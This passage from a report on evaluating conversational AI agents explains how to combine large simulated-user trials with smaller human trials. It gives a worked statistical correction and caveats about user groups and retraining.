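Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. Researchers would report whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stay the same with people. They should also use one set of human conversations to improve the simulator and another to test it, just as designers hold back data to test any other model.

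Designers can also combine the two kinds of trial in one estimate, using a standard method from survey statistics:

corrected success = success with people + λ × (simulated success on all tasks − simulated success on the tasks people did)

Suppose an agent succeeds on 78 per cent of 1,000 tasks with simulated people. Real people then do a random 100 of these tasks with the agent, which succeeds on 64 per cent of them, compared with 76 per cent of the same 100 in simulation. The simulated rate for these 100 tasks is 2 points below the rate for all 1,000, which suggests that they were slightly harder than average. With λ = 1, the corrected rate is therefore 64 + (78 − 76) = 66 per cent. The simulation's general overestimate of success cancels out, so the correction only requires the simulation to be accurate about which tasks are harder.

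This helps more when results with people and results in simulation are more strongly correlated across tasks. If both vary equally, the best value of λ equals the correlation. With that value, 100 human trials are about as informative as 280 without simulation if the correlation is 0.8, but only about as informative as 104 if it is 0.2. Designers can estimate the correlation from the tasks that both people and simulated users did.

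The correction applies only to users like the people in the human trials. Seshadri and colleagues' American participants succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time overall. A correction based on that figure would put the success rate about 5 points too low for speakers of Standard American English and 6 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Designers therefore need enough human trials from each group they want to make claims about. They also need new trials when they change the agent, particularly if they trained it against the simulator, because training may have widened the gap the old trials measured.
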